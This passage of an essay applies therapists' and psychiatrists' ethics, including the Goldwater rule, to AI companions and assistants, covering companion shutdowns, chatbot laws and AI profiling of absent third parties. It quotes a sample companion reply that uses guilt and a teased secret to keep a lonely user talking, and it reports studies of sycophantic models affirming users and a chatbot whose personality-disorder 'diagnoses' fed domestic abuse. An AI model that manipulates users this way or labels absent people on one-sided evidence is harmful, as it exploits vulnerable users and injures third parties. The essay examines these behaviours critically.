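A therapist also may not encourage a client's isolation. A companion can do this without criticising its user's friends. Replika's website advertises a companion that is "Always on your side", and the experiments on sycophancy suggest that a man whose assistant always takes his side becomes less willing to apologise to his wife. Clara should not belittle the people in its user's life, and it could ask how the weekend with his brother went. It should not nag him every evening to make friends, because some people are content with few friends.

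Therapists prepare clients for the end of treatment where they can. In July 2026 ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw user-created companions from Doubao and Qwen, two large Chinese AI apps. ByteDance gave 12 days' notice and kept the data available for another three months. Alibaba gave six days' notice for the companions, and Qwen users were to lose their earlier conversations, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). AP's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* describes Li Linlin, 24, who cried for days and never got to say goodbye to the AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years.

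A company can't promise to run a companion forever, but it could give several months' notice, let users download their conversations, and have the companion talk with them about the ending before the shutdown. When an update changes a companion's personality, the company could keep the old version available for a while. A failing company is the least able to afford this, so it would have to set the money aside earlier.

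### A goodbye at two in the morning

The husband has been talking to Clara since eleven. At two he types, "I should sleep. You're the only one I've talked to all day."

An exploitative reply would be: "Don't go yet. I hate it when you leave me alone, and there's something about your wife I've been wanting to tell you." It presents him as someone who abandons others, which is what he fears people will do to him. It then hints at one more thing to tell him, the tactic that kept people talking longest in the experiments. The reply uses the loneliness he has admitted to keep him awake.

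A cold reply would be: "I am an AI and cannot be your friend. If you are lonely, please contact a mental health professional." This doesn't exploit him, but he has made a slightly embarrassing confession and received a correction and a referral he did not ask for. He may never mention being lonely again. A therapist who responded to a client by reciting the limits of her role would also fail the client, even though she kept the boundary.

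Clara might meet the norm by replying, "That sounds like a long day on your own. Your sister said you could ring any time, and she might like to hear that you got the flat. Sleep well." This responds to what he said and uses what Clara remembers for his benefit. It points him to a particular person who has offered to talk, which is more useful than telling him to seek support. It ends without a question, so he can put the phone down without being rude. Kaffee and colleagues classify follow-up questions as a way of retaining users when they go beyond what the user needs. In one of their tests, Google's Gemma-3 answered an affectionate message partly by asking whether anything was on the user's mind.

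This reply suits a man who is lonely and tired. If he hinted that he did not want to wake up, Clara should ask him directly whether he is thinking of suicide and give him a crisis line, even if that prolongs the conversation. The reply would also become tiresome if he heard about his sister every night. If he has said much the same thing for three months, Clara could point this out one afternoon, when he is less tired and has time to think.

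### Would the ban abolish the product?

A therapist can treat a client who never becomes fond of her, but a companion company's product depends on users becoming attached. A ban on encouraging attachment would leave the company very little to sell, and would take away something that competent adults chose and that may be their only source of conversation. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* remarks that chatbot bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness", and it is fair to ask whether legislators should do that.

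China shows that this worry is realistic. Its rules do not forbid adults from having virtual partners, but the companies behind Doubao and Qwen withdrew theirs from all users. Li compared this to parents separating a couple. AP reports that many Chinese people suspect the government also wants young women to have more children. Nobody has shown that this is the motive, but a state that decides which attachments are healthy may have interests of its own, as Freud did when he advised Frink to marry an heiress.

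The best reply is that attachment differs from its exploitation. The therapist's ban has always allowed a client to fall in love, but the therapist may not take advantage of it. Clara can be affectionate, remember his sister and wish him good night without frightening him into renewing his subscription. The wellbeing app Flourish managed without such tactics, though that does not show that a romantic app could make money without them.

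This reply leaves a hard case. Clara might keep him up until four simply by being good company. If its developer trained it to be good company because long conversations are profitable, is that exploitation? One possible test, as with the surgeon who played on her patient's guilt, is whether a tactic would still work if he knew the reason for it. The plea to stay would probably fail this test, and a good joke would pass. But a cliffhanger would pass too, because television viewers know why episodes end on one and watch the next episode anyway.

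His consent is more useful if he gives it before he becomes attached to the companion. When he signs up, the app could ask him to set a bedtime and a monthly spending limit, and make both slow to undo. This respects his choices better than a ban, but it does nothing for a man who understands the risks, sets no limits and then sees nobody for a year. A therapist would have to raise that with him. It is less clear that a companion company must do the same, because he never asked it to treat him.

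Stricter rules for minors are easier to defend, for the same reasons that schools restrict teachers. The United Kingdom has announced a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that offer sexualised or romantic content, according to Global Times. Such rules depend on age checks, which some minors in China have evaded. The checks can also make adults identify themselves to a company that holds their secrets. Adults can be vulnerable too. NPR describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide after developing a relationship with Google's Gemini. The family alleges that Gemini also encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google says it had referred him to a crisis hotline.

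Companies should therefore not use exploitative tactics on anyone, while romance should be off limits only to children.

### What the law forbids

American law mostly lets adults make their own decisions about relationships with chatbots. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the rules in New York and California with a draft of China's. It finds that the two states treat intimacy as the user's own choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and the relationship as a matter of public concern.

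| Law | Main requirements | Who benefits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 243 (2025) and Adam's Law (signed September 2026) | Notice that a chatbot is not human, if users could be misled; suicide protocol; extra safeguards for children | Everyone for the notice and suicide protocol; children for the rest | Under SB 243, injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
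| New York (in force since November 2025) | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | All users | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Washington: HB 2225 (in force from January 2027) | Regular notices; suicide protocol; measures against manipulative techniques | Everyone for the notices and protocol; minors for manipulation | Consumer-protection law, including private lawsuits |
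| China (in force since July 2026) | No manipulation, inducing dependency or obstructing exit; no virtual partners for minors | All users, with extra rules for minors and the elderly | Regulators can suspend services and impose fines of up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000 |

These laws differ widely in how they treat the exploitative reply at two in the morning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) does not prohibit saying it to an adult who knows that Clara is software. Public.Law's text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires only a reminder that the user is not talking to a human. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) describes the reply almost exactly, since its list of manipulative techniques includes simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation. But the list applies only if the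 company knows that the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors.

Only China's rules would protect the husband. They require a provider to stop promptly when he asks to leave and forbid it to obstruct him by continuing the conversation, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules also forbid providers to make replacing social contact an aim of the service. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the rules, adds that providers must be able to warn users about excessive dependency and guide them on emotional boundaries. The rules also protect the state by forbidding content that departs from "socialist core values".

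The effect of a ban depends partly on how the law defines an AI companion. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), a system counts as one only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A company could remove the unprompted questions and argue that the law no longer applied. NPR reports that some of the state laws passed in 2026, which technology companies helped to draft, exempt most popular chatbots.

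California's Adam's Law covers a chatbot's features as well as what it says. For children, it turns off long-term memory (with some exceptions from age 16) and push notifications by default, and limits use to two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Memory helps make a companion feel like someone who knows the user, so turning it off weakens even harmless attachment. A company that does not check ages must give everyone the children's protections.

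The New York State Senate's bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) would go further for minors by barring flattery and any suggestion of a personal relationship. The attorney general could also make a company give up its profits from a violation, much as English law requires of a disloyal trustee.

The companion laws had produced no widely reported penalties by November 2026, and Washington's had not yet taken effect. The prominent state lawsuits appear to rest mainly on older law. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, alleging that its products were defective and designed to put engagement before children's wellbeing, according to Reuters' *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*. The company says it prioritises safety. Texas accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection law with a chatbot addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT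 Safety Claims*. California sued OpenAI in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

China's rules changed products before regulators had to punish anyone. The largest fine is only twice what New York can seek for a single day, but Chinese regulators can also close a service, which may explain why companies withdrew features so quickly. Lin Jing now sees pop-ups telling her how long she has been chatting. ByteDance has sent its former companion users to another of its apps, so some of the relationships may have moved there.

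### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its *Model Spec*. The section accepts that some people will treat the assistant as a companion, but the model should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. That December OpenAI added separate principles for teenagers, which rule out immersive romantic role-play. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should consider whether people would, on reflection, approve of their reliance on it. Claude may give emotional support, but should also help the person find other sources of it.

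OpenAI's rule depends on what happens to the user's other relationships, which an outsider could in principle check. Anthropic's rule leaves more room for an adult who has thought about it and prefers to spend his evenings with an AI system. Its weakness is that a man in love with Clara will probably approve of his reliance whenever he is asked, just as lovesick therapists approve of theirs.

A published rule does not show how a model behaves. Kaffee and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July 2025, before these provisions appeared. Repeating their test on current models would show whether they now set more boundaries.

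Both documents are also mainly rules for what a model says, whereas a therapist's ethics also cover her fees, her letters and how she closes her practice. At an AI company, people set the prices, send the notifications and decide when to retire a model. For example, a model that wishes the husband good night has no control over the discount offer he receives five minutes later.

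## Why may psychiatrists not diagnose people they have not examined?

While still in therapy, the husband might have shown his therapist some of his wife's messages and asked whether his wife was a narcissist. The therapist would have heard about the wife for months but never met her. Most professional rules protect clients, and the wife is not one, but the professions also restrict what practitioners may say about people they have not examined. The best-known restriction, the Goldwater rule, came out of an American presidential election.

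### A survey about a candidate

In July 1964, a week after the Republican Party nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president, Ralph Ginzburg sent a questionnaire to 12,356 psychiatrists. Ginzburg published *Fact*, a magazine that regularly attacked conservative politicians. He asked only whether the psychiatrists believed Goldwater was psychologically fit to serve as president, and left room for comments. Of the 2,417 who replied, 571 said they did not know enough about Goldwater to answer, 657 thought he was fit and 1,189 thought he was unfit (Kroll and Pouncey, 2016, *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*).

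Before publication, the American Psychiatric Association's medical director warned Ginzburg that such answers were not valid without a clinical examination, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Ginzburg still announced on the cover that 1,189 psychiatrists considered Goldwater unfit. Four-fifths of the psychiatrists he asked had not answered, and slightly more than half of those who answered did not call Goldwater unfit. *Fact* printed 38 pages of their comments. Some defended Goldwater or criticised the survey, but others called him "paranoid", an "anal character" and a "dangerous lunatic", or speculated that he identified more with his mother than with his father.

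Goldwater sued Ginzburg and the magazine for libel. In 1966 a jury awarded him $1 for the harm he had suffered and $75,000 to punish the defendants. An appeals court upheld the award, and in 1970 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, although two justices thought the Constitution protected the magazine. In 1973 the psychiatrists' own association addressed their conduct, which the lawsuit had not done, by including the Goldwater rule as Section 7.3 of its first code of ethics.

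### What the rule forbids

Section 7.3 applies to people who are in the public eye or have disclosed information about themselves through the media. When journalists ask about such a person, a psychiatrist may share her general expertise, but "it is unethical for a psychiatrist to offer a professional opinion" about him unless she has examined him and has proper authorization to speak. A psychiatrist who has treated a senator therefore still needs his permission to give her opinion of him. A senator's invitation to diagnose him on television is also not enough if the psychiatrist hasn't examined him.

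Sharing general expertise can come very close to diagnosing someone. In 2008, after a sexual scandal involving Eliot Spitzer, then governor of New York, the psychiatrist Richard Friedman wrote that it was unethical for anyone who had not examined Spitzer to call him a narcissist. But he thought a psychiatrist could describe a narcissistic personality, as long as she added that she did not mean Spitzer. Readers would probably still conclude that Spitzer was a narcissist.

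In March 2017, two months after Donald Trump became president, the American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee issued an opinion on the rule, which *APA Reaffirms Support for Goldwater Rule* (2017) announced. The committee said that the rule covers every professional opinion, not only diagnoses, so even saying that a politician has no mental disorder would break it. Critics saw this as an extension of the rule, although the 1973 text already referred to "a professional opinion". According to the Medical Independent, Allen Dyer, who helped write the rule, has argued that it was meant to guide a psychiatrist's judgment, not to impose an absolute ban. Under the committee's reading, a psychiatrist may still criticise a president as a citizen, but not in her professional role.

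The Goldwater Rule binds only members of the American Psychiatric Association. The American Psychoanalytic Association would regard a member's public diagnosis of a politician as "unprofessional and alarming but not an ethical violation", according to Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (2017). As of 2017, the American Psychiatric Association had never penalised a member for breaking the rule, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

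### Two other versions

In late 2017 the American Medical Association adopted a similar rule, under which doctors should refrain from making clinical diagnoses of public officials, celebrities and other people in the news whom they have not had the opportunity to examine. It applies to doctors in all specialties, but it restricts fewer statements than the psychiatrists' rule because it covers only diagnoses. A doctor could say that a senator's slurred speech worries her without breaking it.

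Standard 9.01 of the American Psychological Association's code does not distinguish public figures from other people. Psychologists must base their opinions on enough information to support them, and must normally examine a person before describing that person's psychological characteristics. If an examination isn't practical despite reasonable efforts, they may still give an opinion, but they must document those efforts, explain how the missing information affects the opinion's reliability, and limit their conclusions accordingly. If the question doesn't call for an examination, as in a review of records, they must say so and name their sources.

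People disagree about how much this permits. In 2016 the association's president, Susan McDaniel, read the code to mean that psychologists should not diagnose living public figures in the media unless they had examined them. Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam, in *The Goldwater Rule*, maintain that psychologists have no comparable rule. The code's wording is closer to their view, because it provides for cases in which an examination is not possible. But a psychologist who had only watched a politician's speeches would have to limit her conclusions so much that few journalists would want them.

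### Four reasons that support different rules

Defenders of the Goldwater rule give four main reasons for it: a remote diagnosis is likely to be wrong, the person has not consented to it, it stigmatises people with mental illness, and it damages public trust in psychiatry. Each reason alone would justify a different rule.

| Reason | What it would forbid | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Any opinion without enough evidence, even after a hurried interview | A diagnosis from excellent records, with or without consent |
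| Lack of consent | Even a correct diagnosis, if the person did not agree to it | An opinion the person asked for, however thin the evidence |
| Stigma | Using the name of a disorder to discredit somebody, living or dead | Calling a leader reckless without suggesting that he is ill |
| Loss of credibility | Foolish public statements on any subject | A confidential profile written for a government |

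Section 7.3 requires an examination because psychiatrists can misjudge people they have not examined, and authorization because people have a right to be left alone. Psychiatrists can also misjudge private people, who have at least as much right to be left alone, so neither reason explains why the section mentions only people in the public eye. The concern for credibility explains this limit best, because opinions about famous people are the ones that embarrass the profession. Kroll and Pouncey, both psychiatrists, conclude that the rule's real purpose is to prevent embarrassment. They therefore consider it a rule of etiquette that does not belong in a code of ethics.

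### Does an examination make a diagnosis more reliable?

According to an American Psychiatric Association statement quoted in the Canadian Medical Association Journal (CMAJ), a proper diagnosis requires the person's medical and psychiatric history and a complete examination of their mental state. Psychiatrists often speak to the person's family too, with the person's permission. Television appearances and tweets cannot replace these sources of information.

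Kroll and Pouncey object that clinicians regularly diagnose people they have not met. Insurance reviewers decide from records whether a patient needs treatment. When a patient's family sues over his suicide, expert witnesses must diagnose him from the files. Until recently, psychiatrists seeking board certification had to diagnose a patient from a videotaped interview. Biographers diagnose the dead, and Erik Erikson's psychological study of Gandhi won a Pulitzer Prize. Interviews also have weaknesses, because patients try to make a good impression and may not understand their own motives.

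These examples show that an interview is not always necessary, but some are poor evidence that diagnoses made without one are accurate. A prize committee does not check diagnoses, and, as Kroll and Pouncey acknowledge, insurance reviewers have a reason to keep costs down. A patient's file, unlike a politician's speeches, also usually contains the findings of someone who examined him.

The audience matters too. Benoit Mulsant, a psychiatrist at the University of Toronto, told CMAJ that judges who request such assessments understand their limits, as does the CIA, which commissions psychiatric profiles of foreign leaders. A television audience may not understand those limits.

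Lilienfeld and his colleagues make a stronger objection. They argue that research has cast doubt on the validity of unstructured interviews, in which the clinician asks whatever seems useful, but has supported the use of reports from people who know the person and the record of what he has done in his life. For example, a man can charm a psychiatrist for an hour more easily than he can hide how he has treated his employees for thirty years.

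The usual reply is that remote opinions about politicians rarely use these sources well. Discursive of Tunbridge Wells, a British university's psychology blog, accepts that structured assessments improve on ordinary interviews, but doubts that cable news and social media combined with partisan feeling will. People who know a president well are usually his allies or his enemies, and he employs staff to shape what everyone else sees.

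The *Fact* survey is some evidence of the problem. Among the 1,846 psychiatrists who gave a definite answer, 64% found Goldwater unfit and 36% found him fit, though all relied on much the same public record. This evidence is limited, because Ginzburg asked about fitness rather than any disorder, and psychiatrists who have examined a patient also disagree. Still, a voter who asked one of these psychiatrists would have learned little about Goldwater.

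### Is there a duty to warn?

In February 2017, 35 mental health professionals wrote to the *New York Times* that Trump's "grave emotional instability" made him incapable of serving safely as president, as Scientific American reported. Later that year, 27 professionals published a book arguing that his mental state endangered the country. They invoked a duty to warn, which they compared to a therapist's duty to protect someone a patient has threatened. The book's editor, the psychiatrist Bandy Lee, has argued that she was assessing Trump's dangerousness, not diagnosing him, and that she could assess it without examining him.

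Kroll and Pouncey go further and call the Goldwater rule unethical if it suppresses discussion of dangerous leaders. They point out that the same ethics code urges psychiatrists to advise governments and educate the public, and allows them to break a patient's confidence when the danger is serious. It would be odd for the code to require more silence about someone who was never a patient.

David Goldbloom, a Canadian psychiatrist, replied in CMAJ that a duty to warn depends on a proper evaluation, because breaking confidentiality takes away a basic freedom and nobody can justify that "from having read an article or watched television". This reply is incomplete, since commenting on a president's speeches doesn't break confidentiality. A better reply is that the therapist in *Tarasoff* knew something the victim did not, whereas voters can read a president's posts for themselves. The psychiatrist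 adds only her interpretation, so the case for a duty to warn depends on whether that interpretation is reliable.

Experts sometimes see more than other people. *Do doctors have a duty to hold their silence* (Greenhalgh, 2017) quotes a doctor who asks what to do if a neighbour who drives a school bus seems to have poor eyesight. Most people would want the doctor to speak up. She could report that he had driven through two red lights and ask for an eye test, without announcing that he had glaucoma. Three psychiatrists did something similar in November 2016, when they wrote to President Obama that they could not diagnose Trump but strongly recommended that he have an impartial medical evaluation before taking office.

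The biographer Michael D'Antonio argues in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *In Trump’s wake, psychiatry is challenged* that the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 proved the warnings about Trump right and showed that psychiatrists can reliably assess fitness from a distance. But one case cannot show that the method is reliable. Commentators have also called Nixon paranoid and Clinton a narcissist, and one psychiatrist has written books analysing both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. To judge the method, somebody would have to count how often such warnings were right and how often they were wrong, and it would be hard to agree on which were which.

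Defenders of the rule have weakened their case by making exceptions for foreigners. In 2011 Friedman criticised psychiatrists who had commented on Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the former head of the International Monetary Fund, but suggested in the same article that Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had a severe personality disorder. He had also defended Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who profiled leaders for the CIA and told Congress in 1991 that Saddam Hussein was a malignant narcissist. Post had relied on biographies and interviews with people who knew Hussein. Kroll and Pouncey observe that Post was as likely to be wrong about Hussein as about an American, and that the consequences of a mistake were greater. Post later called the rule "a masterpiece of contradictions", according to Psychiatric News' *Session on Goldwater Rule Elicits Diverse Reactions From Participants* (2017).

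### The 2026 dispute

By 2026 the argument had moved from Trump's personality to whether his mental abilities were declining. In April David Nicholl, a neurologist, and Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, warned against diagnosing him from media clips in an opinion article in *The BMJ*, summarised by BMJ Group (2026). One suggested condition, a form of dementia that changes behaviour, could not be diagnosed without a full clinical assessment and brain imaging. They distinguished a diagnosis from "clinically informed concerns", and agreed with the psychiatrists of 2016 that an impartial assessment was appropriate.

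A week later, 36 doctors and other mental health professionals issued a statement calling for Trump's immediate and lawful removal from office. Two Democratic senators had the statement entered in the Congressional Record, according to *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026), a post by IPPNW, a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Abraham's *A Statement of Medical Concern about the President of the United States* contains the full text. The signatories, who included Kroll and Pouncey, said they included both Republicans and Democrats. They admitted that they had not examined Trump and wrote that a formal diagnosis was not their role. But they also described "delusional beliefs" and deteriorating cognition, and gave their "expert opinion" that he was mentally unfit to be president.

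Whether this statement is permissible depends on which rule applies. It breaks the psychiatrists' rule as the 2017 committee interpreted it, at least for signatories who belong to the association. It may comply with the American Medical Association's version, because it names no disease. A psychologist who signed it would probably violate Standard 9.01, because the statement discloses that no examination took place but does not limit its conclusions accordingly.

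Lee, who also signed, said in Between The Lines' *Trump's Mental Instability and Unilateral Presidential Powers Risk Global Catastrophe* that the two senators had asked for the statement. Their request gave the doctors an official audience, but senators cannot consent on a president's behalf, and these two had not arranged an examination. Medical Brief's *Three dozen senior doctors declare Trump mentally unfit to serve* reports that Prudence Gourguechon, another signatory, compared the statement to expert evidence before "the court of public opinion", but in a real court the other side could cross-examine the experts and call its own.

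The dispute continued before the midterm elections in November. According to IBTimes UK's *Psychiatrist Claims Trump Needs 'Hospital-Level Care' Ahead of Midterms*, a report that Lee published in 2024 gave Trump 36 out of 40 on a standard checklist for psychopathy. She had not examined him, and the newspaper had not verified her method. According to IBTimes UK's *Clinical Psychologist Argues Donald Trump Is So 'Dangerous'*, when the psychologist Vincent Greenwood called Trump a psychopath, a White House spokesman accused him of "armchair diagnosis for political purposes". The spokesman then advised Greenwood to seek psychiatric help for "Trump Derangement Syndrome", a political insult.

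### Which reasons survive?

The argument from unreliability still holds, but it supports requiring enough evidence rather than an interview in every case. What counts as enough depends on the claim. Recordings might show that a politician speaks less fluently than he did ten years ago, but they cannot show whether the cause is dementia, medication or tiredness. Standard 9.01 handles this better than the Goldwater rule because it requires psychologists to match their conclusions to their evidence.

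Consent is a weaker reason when the person is a president. He has not confided anything to the psychiatrists who comment on him, and voters do not need his permission to judge whether he is fit for office. Consent matters much more for a private person. CMAJ describes an optician in Ontario who discovered during a legal battle that his opponents had commissioned a psychiatric opinion on him, based only on emails and a few documents. The medical regulator at first found nothing wrong, but after an appeal it said that the psychiatrist should not have released the findings without the man's consent. The optician had not sought public attention, and a stranger's opinion could have damaged him in a case he had to fight. The Goldwater rule protects public figures, who have the weakest claim to be left alone, and does not mention private people like him.

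The concern about stigma still holds, mainly as a reason to leave diagnoses out of political arguments. Mental Health Today's *Can we stop 'diagnosing' Trump?* warns that remote diagnosis turns a mental health concern into a slur. A diagnosis also doesn't settle whether someone is fit for office. Nicholl and Greenhalgh point out that a person can be mentally ill and fit for office, or mentally well and unfit for it. Historians often describe Abraham Lincoln as depressed, but few think he should have resigned.

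Protecting the profession's reputation is the weakest reason for punishing psychiatrists who diagnose people they have not examined. When the Fox News psychiatrist Keith Ablow wrote in 2012 that Newt Gingrich's infidelities might make him a stronger president, colleagues criticised him publicly, but Kroll and Pouncey found no critic who blamed psychiatry as a whole. Defenders of the rule can answer that distrust might keep sick people away from treatment, which would be a real harm, but nobody in this debate has measured it. A rule against misleading the public would address that harm without punishing psychiatrists merely for embarrassing the profession.

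The wife has a stronger claim to protection than Goldwater had. She is a private person, she does not know anyone is discussing her, and her husband may use the answer against her in their next quarrel. The therapist can tell him that she cannot judge his wife from his account and a few messages, and ask what his wife does that makes him think of that word.

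## Should AI systems profile people outside the conversation?

Suppose a husband has moved out and is arguing with his wife by text about selling their house. His therapist will not say whether she is a narcissist, so he pastes a month of her messages into an AI assistant and asks it instead. His wife is a third party, someone a user asks an AI system about but who is not using it herself.

Three other requests look similar. A voter asks whether a senator running for re-election has dementia. An employer uploads two years of a job candidate's social media posts and asks whether she is emotionally stable. A week after his first question, the husband asks which of his wife's fears would make her accept less for the house.

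Some assistants can build such profiles without an upload. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that assistants with access to a user's email, calendar and documents can combine scattered information about the people in the user's life. Researchers have paid these people little attention. Of the 123 cases the review recorded of other people's involvement with somebody's assistant, only eight came about, as the wife's did, through information in another person's data.

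### Four requests and four objections

The four objections behind the Goldwater rule (unreliability, lack of consent, stigma and loss of trust) apply very differently to these requests.

| Request | Unreliability | Lack of consent | Stigma | Loss of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is my wife a narcissist? | Serious: one side of a quarrel | Partial: it is his life too, but she wrote to him in private | Serious if he repeats it | Slight |
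| Does the senator have dementia? | Moderate: a long public record, but a staged one | Slight for what he does in public | Serious for everyone with dementia | Serious: millions may get the same answer |
| Is this candidate stable? | Serious: posts show what she chose to post | Serious: she can hardly refuse | Serious: it may cost her the job | Moderate |
| What is my wife afraid of? | None: accuracy makes it worse | Serious: she would never agree | Varies: he may threaten to expose an illness | Slight |

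Unreliability is the main objection to the husband's first question, but it isn't an objection to his second. If the assistant correctly works out that his wife dreads being alone, he can frighten her into accepting a bad deal. It is fair for him to ask what she wants most from the settlement, because an offer that lets her keep the piano would still appeal to her if she knew why he had made it.

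The candidate consented to less scrutiny than the senator, who asked the public to judge him. She asked an employer to judge whether she could do a job, not to look for signs of mental illness. The employer also has a reason to tolerate mistakes, because with a thousand applicants even a weak test may slightly improve the average hire, and the people it wrongly rejects never find out why.

An AI system doesn't belong to a profession whose reputation it could damage, but the objection about trust still matters for the voter. When a psychiatrist diagnoses a senator on television, his staff and other psychiatrists can answer her. An assistant can give the same opinion privately to a million voters in the week before an election, and the senator can't correct it if he never hears it. *AI Gossip* (2025) compares chatbots' remarks about absent people to human gossip, and discusses chatbots' unsubstantiated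 criticism of the journalist Kevin Roose when his friends and colleagues asked about him. An assistant could still compare the senator's recent speeches with older ones and report what doctors have said about him, without offering its own diagnosis.

### How accurate are diagnoses from text?

Models have done surprisingly well at assessing people from their own words, though not as well as the headline figures suggest. *Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models with six experienced clinicians on the life stories of seven Polish adults, transcribed from interviews of about an hour. Three had borderline personality disorder (which involves unstable moods and relationships), three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was healthy. Four other clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. The models and clinicians each named a disorder and rated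 its severity. Over both tasks, two of Google's Gemini Pro models averaged 65% and the clinicians 44%.

This compares the best of 16 models with the average clinician. When scored only on naming the disorder, 12 of the models got 57%, against 51% for the clinicians. A model could get 57%, or four out of seven, by recognising the borderline patients and the healthy volunteer but none of the three narcissistic patients, and this is roughly what happened. The models recognised narcissistic disorder in only 3.5% of their attempts at those patients, compared with a third for the clinicians. The clinicians also disagreed widely with one another, so a transcript may be weak evidence for a diagnosis. They labelled 19% of their diagnoses as guesses, while none of the models' diagnoses were labelled that way.

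Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the models avoided the word "narcissist" because developers train them to be agreeable and the label would have insulted the person telling the story. If so, models might not avoid the word when the husband asks about his wife, because it would insult someone else and might please him. The study did not test this.

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on interviews in which 555 American adults described stressful experiences. The models judged whether each person had an anxiety disorder, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or any mental disorder, and the researchers checked the answers against structured clinical interviews. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%. The highest figure was for depression, which only 15% of participants had, so always answering "no" would have been right 85% of the time. For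 anxiety, always answering "no" would have slightly beaten the best model.

The researchers also examined the explanations that one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, wrote for its answers. When it missed an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress, it had often listed the symptoms but also mentioned that the person was coping or had support. Such explanations may not show how a model reached its answer. But if models do discount symptoms when a person seems to be coping or has support, whoever describes that person can strongly influence the result. The husband will remember that his wife screamed at him, and may not think to mention that she runs a school and has kept the same friends for twenty years.

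### Why is the husband's account worse evidence?

The wife could say what she was thinking when she sent the messages, but her husband can only guess. A personality disorder is a lasting pattern across many situations, but he has seen her mostly at home and, lately, in a failing marriage. The messages are her own words, though he chose which ones to paste, and she wrote them to someone she was fighting with.

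*ASIDE* (2026), a paper on couples in conflict, reports that people in a quarrel tend to dwell on their partner's intentions, which they must infer from incomplete evidence. It cites 25 experiments in which people judged another person more accurately after asking for that person's view, but not after trying to imagine it. Telling the assistant to consider the wife's side is therefore a poor substitute for asking her, because the assistant can only invent her side from facts her husband supplied.

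Reports from people who know someone well can improve a diagnosis, as critics of the Goldwater rule rightly argue. But a careful assessor collects several such reports, asks everyone similar questions and compares the answers. The assistant can't make that comparison because it has only one report, from a man who wants more money for the house.

Models often fail to allow for uncertainty about what an absent person meant. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 24 ambiguous situations in March 2025. In one, a woman laughed at everything the user said all evening, then left without mentioning another meeting. Only nine of the 72 replies left the uncertainty in place. In the romantic cases, 10 of 18 replies developed the user's hunch into a firmer story. The test was strict. A reply that recommended a gentle talk with a friend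 about an unpaid debt counted as settling the matter, although talking to him is a good way to find out. One researcher coded all the replies, and newer models may do better.

How a user tells the story can also change the answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to assign blame in 2,939 Reddit disputes. Trivial edits changed the verdict 7.5% of the time, about as often as the models contradicted themselves without any edits. Retelling the same events from a different narrative point of view changed it 24.3% of the time. The wife's version would probably change even more verdicts, because it would add new facts.

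A cautious husband might ask the assistant whether it is sure. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) put that question to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, using 2,400 prompts about romantic problems. They report that the models were more likely to accept the user's premises in their second reply than in their first. This result is tentative because the researchers used another model to detect the acceptance, and its scores sometimes differed considerably from human ones.

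None of these studies asked an assistant to diagnose the absent person. A direct test could adapt the 60 disputes in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), each written from both sides with the same facts to detect whether a model favours whoever is speaking. Researchers could give an assistant each version, ask whether the other party has a personality disorder, and count how often it diagnoses both parties to the same dispute.

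Limited evidence suggests that users can push current assistants into a diagnosis. In a test conversation in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a 16-year-old with nightmares about an aunt's violence asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 about post-traumatic stress disorder. After the teenager complained that the chatbot was sending them away, it said that the disorder was likely. This was one conversation, and the diagnosis was of the user, but a husband who wants an answer about someone else can press an assistant in the same way.

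### When a label becomes a weapon

The husband may ask his first question in good faith and still use the answer against his wife. Dupré, in *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking*, interviewed a woman whose fiancé had turned to ChatGPT for "therapy" in 2024. He told it what she said and did, and sent her screenshots of it diagnosing her with personality disorders. "Why would it say this about you, if this is not true?" he asked. She says he became violent, and after they separated he posted accusations against her online and published her children's names. ChatGPT may not have caused the violence, since his mental state was deteriorating for reasons nobody has established. But it gave him accusations that seemed to come from a neutral expert.

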